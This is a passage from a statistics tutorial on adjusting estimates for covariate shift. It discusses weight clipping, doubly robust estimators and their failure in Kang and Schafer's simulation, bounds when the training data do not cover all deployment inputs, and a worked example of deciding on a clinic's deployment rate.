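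Clipping correct weights can add bias while barely raising the effective sample size. If the weights are $2x$ and the analyst caps them at 1.5, the effective sample size rises only from 75% to 78% of $n$, and the estimated mean input falls to 0.65. Clipping suits ratios with long tails. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, cite a result that kernel regression weighted by truncated ratios achieves the best possible error rate when the ratio is unbounded but its square has a finite average. Kang and Schafer treat a few enormous weights as a sign that the model behind them has failed. They advise against deleting the records with those weights, because these records carry the most information about the people missing from the sample.

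A softer version raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1/2 turns the weights $2x$ into weights proportional to $\sqrt x$. This raises the effective sample size, but the estimated mean input is only 0.60, which leaves 40% of the shift uncorrected. Zhang and colleagues average over several powers because the best one depends on the noise, the shift and the misfit of the prediction model, which the analyst doesn't know.

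### Doubly robust estimation

If the gap in the outcome model's predictions estimates the bias, the obvious next step is to subtract it. This gives the *doubly robust* estimator. For weights that average 1 over the training inputs, it is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{\text{deployment}} \hat m(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{\text{training}} w(x)\,\big(y-\hat m(x)\big).$$

The first term predicts the outcome for every deployment input, and the second uses weighted training residuals to correct the predictions. Let $m(x)$ be the true average outcome at $x$, the same in both populations. In large samples the error is

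$$E_g[\hat m(X)-m(X)] + E_f\big[w(X)(m(X)-\hat m(X))\big].$$

By the weighting identity, the first average equals $-E_f[r(X)(m(X)-\hat m(X))]$, so the total is

$$E_f\big[(w(X)-r(X))\,(m(X)-\hat m(X))\big].$$

The error is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is right. If both are slightly wrong, the error is at most the product of their root mean squared errors, as in the debiased conformal test. Analysts usually use cross-fitting, in which each record's prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that record. The implementation in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) does this, with a ratio from a domain classifier.

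The same idea works for training a model. Lee and Ma show that the trained model's extra error in deployment is at most four times the product of the two errors, plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. Their result assumes that outcomes and estimates are bounded and that the model class contains the true relationship. Between training and deployment, only the average outcome at each input has to stay the same, which is a weaker condition than full covariate shift.

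The protection disappears when both models are badly wrong. Kang and Schafer simulated a population with a mean outcome of 210, in which half of the people did not respond. The respondents play the part of the training data and the whole population that of deployment. The analyst sees distorted versions of the four variables that matter, so a linear outcome model and a logistic response model are both wrong. Neither looks wrong. In one sample the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and the usual plots showed nothing alarming. With samples of 1,000, and both models wrong, they found:

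| Method | Average error | Root mean squared error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression predictions only | −0.84 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weighting only | 5.05 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust | −21.03 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

When either model was correct, the doubly robust estimate was almost unbiased. When both were wrong, its root mean squared error was 12.96 with 200 people, and it got worse with more data. A few huge weights multiplied residuals that should have averaged out. Rescaling the weights to average 1 helped, but none of the doubly robust methods tested beat plain regression.

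It is unclear how typical this result is. Kang and Schafer's *Rejoinder* (2008) reports the critics' objection that the wrong regression was so close to correct that it was bound to win, and replies that the�simulation matched the strength of the relationships to a real study. *Cross-Fitted Doubly Robust Estimation with Student-t Outcome Engines* (2026) found every method nearly unbiased in a simulation where the models omitted nonlinear terms, but acknowledges that the test was too mild to distinguish the methods.

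In the running example, regression alone can be more accurate than weighting or the doubly robust estimate. Suppose the outcome is 1 with probability $x^2$, so the true rate in deployment is 50%. The unweighted line $x - 1/6$ is the wrong outcome model, but its average prediction in deployment is also exactly 50%. LLR's limiting weights alone give 52.5%, and the doubly robust estimate is 51.3%. The regression estimate is right because least squares makes the training residuals uncorrelated with $x$ and the true ratio is a multiple of $x$, so the doubly robust correction only adds error.

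Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025), in *Rescuing double robustness*, limit the damage by clipping the correction so that the result lies between the regression estimate and the weighted estimate. In their replication of Kang and Schafer's design, the clipped estimator matched the ordinary one when at least one model was right and did much better when both were wrong. Clipping can't help if the regression and weighted estimates are both too high or both too low.

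### Weighting in fewer dimensions

When many covariates make the density ratio hard to estimate, an analyst can weight by the density ratio of a learned summary of them, as Jiao and colleagues do. Their bounds show that most of the gain in high dimensions can depend on computing the weights from the summary. If the network learns a summary but the weights still come from the original inputs, the predictor converges faster, but the error in the ratio still shrinks at the slow rate set by the number of original inputs.

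The drawback is that the labelled data must be split further, because the summary and the predictor use separate parts. The stated ratio now applies to the summary, so the analyst must run the DRPT on the summaries of both groups. A pass is not evidence that the summary has kept every relevant input, such as the patients' age.

### Narrower claims, bounds and labels

If the training data cover only some of the deployment inputs, the analyst can limit the claim to those inputs. Laghuvarapu and colleagues' *selective kernel mean matching* automates their selection. It gives each deployment input a selection weight between 0 and 1, and each training point an importance weight below a cap. It chooses both sets of weights together to minimise the MMD while keeping at least a chosen share of the deployment inputs. It then drops the inputs with low selection weights and repeats ordinary kernel mean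 matching on the rest. The coverage guarantee holds only for the inputs that remain.

Suppose the training inputs in the running example were all above 0.5, and the outcome is 1 with probability $x$. The analyst could estimate a rate of 77.8% for the three quarters of the deployment population above 0.5. The rate for the remaining quarter could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate lies between 58.3% and 83.3%. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) derives such worst-case bounds for treatment effects, and narrower ones for analysts willing to assume limits on the unseen outcomes. For example, if the analyst assumes that the rate below 0.5 is between 10% and 50%, the bounds on the overall rate narrow to 60.8% and 70.8%.

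Bounds can also allow for uncertainty about the ratio itself. If the analyst believes that the true ratio is within a factor of 1.3 of LLR's limiting weights at every input, the highest possible rate comes from multiplying the weights by 1.3 above some cut-off and dividing them by 1.3 below it. The cut-off is chosen so that the weights still average 1. Here the cut-off is 0.79, and the maximum rate is 73%. The reverse pattern gives a minimum of 62%. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) solves a similar problem as a linear program and also finds nearly all weights at one limit or the other.

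The factor is a judgement, and 1.3 is too small here because LLR's weights exceed the true ones by more than that below about 0.13. The interval still contains the true 66.7%, but the assumption no longer guarantees that it will. The analyst could have seen the problem from the regional table, where the lowest region already needs a correction of 0.63. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) adds a second factor that limits how far the outcome at a given input may have changed, which widens the bounds further.

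The most expensive remedy is usually to label some deployment data, and it is the only one here that also deals directly with a changed outcome. A random sample of $k$ labelled deployment records can correct the outcome model's predictions:

$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{\text{deployment}}\hat m(x) + \frac1k\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(y-\hat m(x)\big).$$

This is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference*, a method that Testa and colleagues relate to their own. It resembles the doubly robust estimator, but its residuals come from deployment data, so it needs no density ratio. It fails if the labelled records aren't a random sample, for instance when only patients who return for a second visit have recorded outcomes.

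### Testing the replacement

The DRPT's guarantee no longer applies if, after a rejection, the analyst studies the witness function, adds a feature and runs the test again on the same inputs. The new ratio then depends on the test data, because the analyst chose the feature for removing the discrepancy in this sample, including the part that was noise.

The fix is to set aside a third part of the data at the start and leave it unused until the new ratio is final. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) uses the same principle to test whether two populations are equal, learning a witness function on one part of the data and testing it on another. An analyst with no data to spare can instead write down a short list of candidate ratios before looking at the data, then test them all on one sample. As with a confidence set, this needs no correction for the length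 of the list.

The more wrong ratios you try, the more likely one is to pass, even if you test each on fresh data. If the test rejects each wrong ratio 30% of the time, the first one will probably pass. Even if it rejects each one 70% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five wrong ratios passes.

### A worked decision

An analyst has 6,000 labelled training records and 6,000 unlabelled deployment inputs from the running example. The outcome is 1 with probability $x^2$, but the analyst doesn't know this. The clinic needs to know the deployment rate to within three percentage points. The analyst divides each sample into three parts of 2,000.

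LLR in $x$, fitted on the first part, has a p-value of 0.01 on the second. An outcome model with $x$ and $x^2$ then gives an average prediction of 52.5% over the weighted training inputs and 50.0% over the deployment inputs. The gap is 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.0. The bias could easily exceed three points, so the analyst rejects the weights. The regional counts show an excess at both ends, so the analyst adds $\log x$ and refits on the first two parts.

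Suppose that on the third part the new ratio gets a p-value of 0.40 and the gap is 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 2.2. The whole interval is within the tolerance, and the doubly robust estimate is about 50%, give or take 1.4 points. The analyst accepts the ratio for this purpose.

The estimate still assumes that patients with the same score have the same outcomes in both populations. Labelling 200 random deployment records would detect a change of about eight points in the overall rate with 80% power, but would usually miss a change of three. About 760 labelled records, combined with the outcome model's predictions, would estimate the overall rate to within three points without a density ratio. If the clinic can afford 760 labels, it should use them instead of the weights. If it can afford only 200, it should use the doubly robust estimate and state that a change of a few points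 in the outcome rate could have gone unnoticed.
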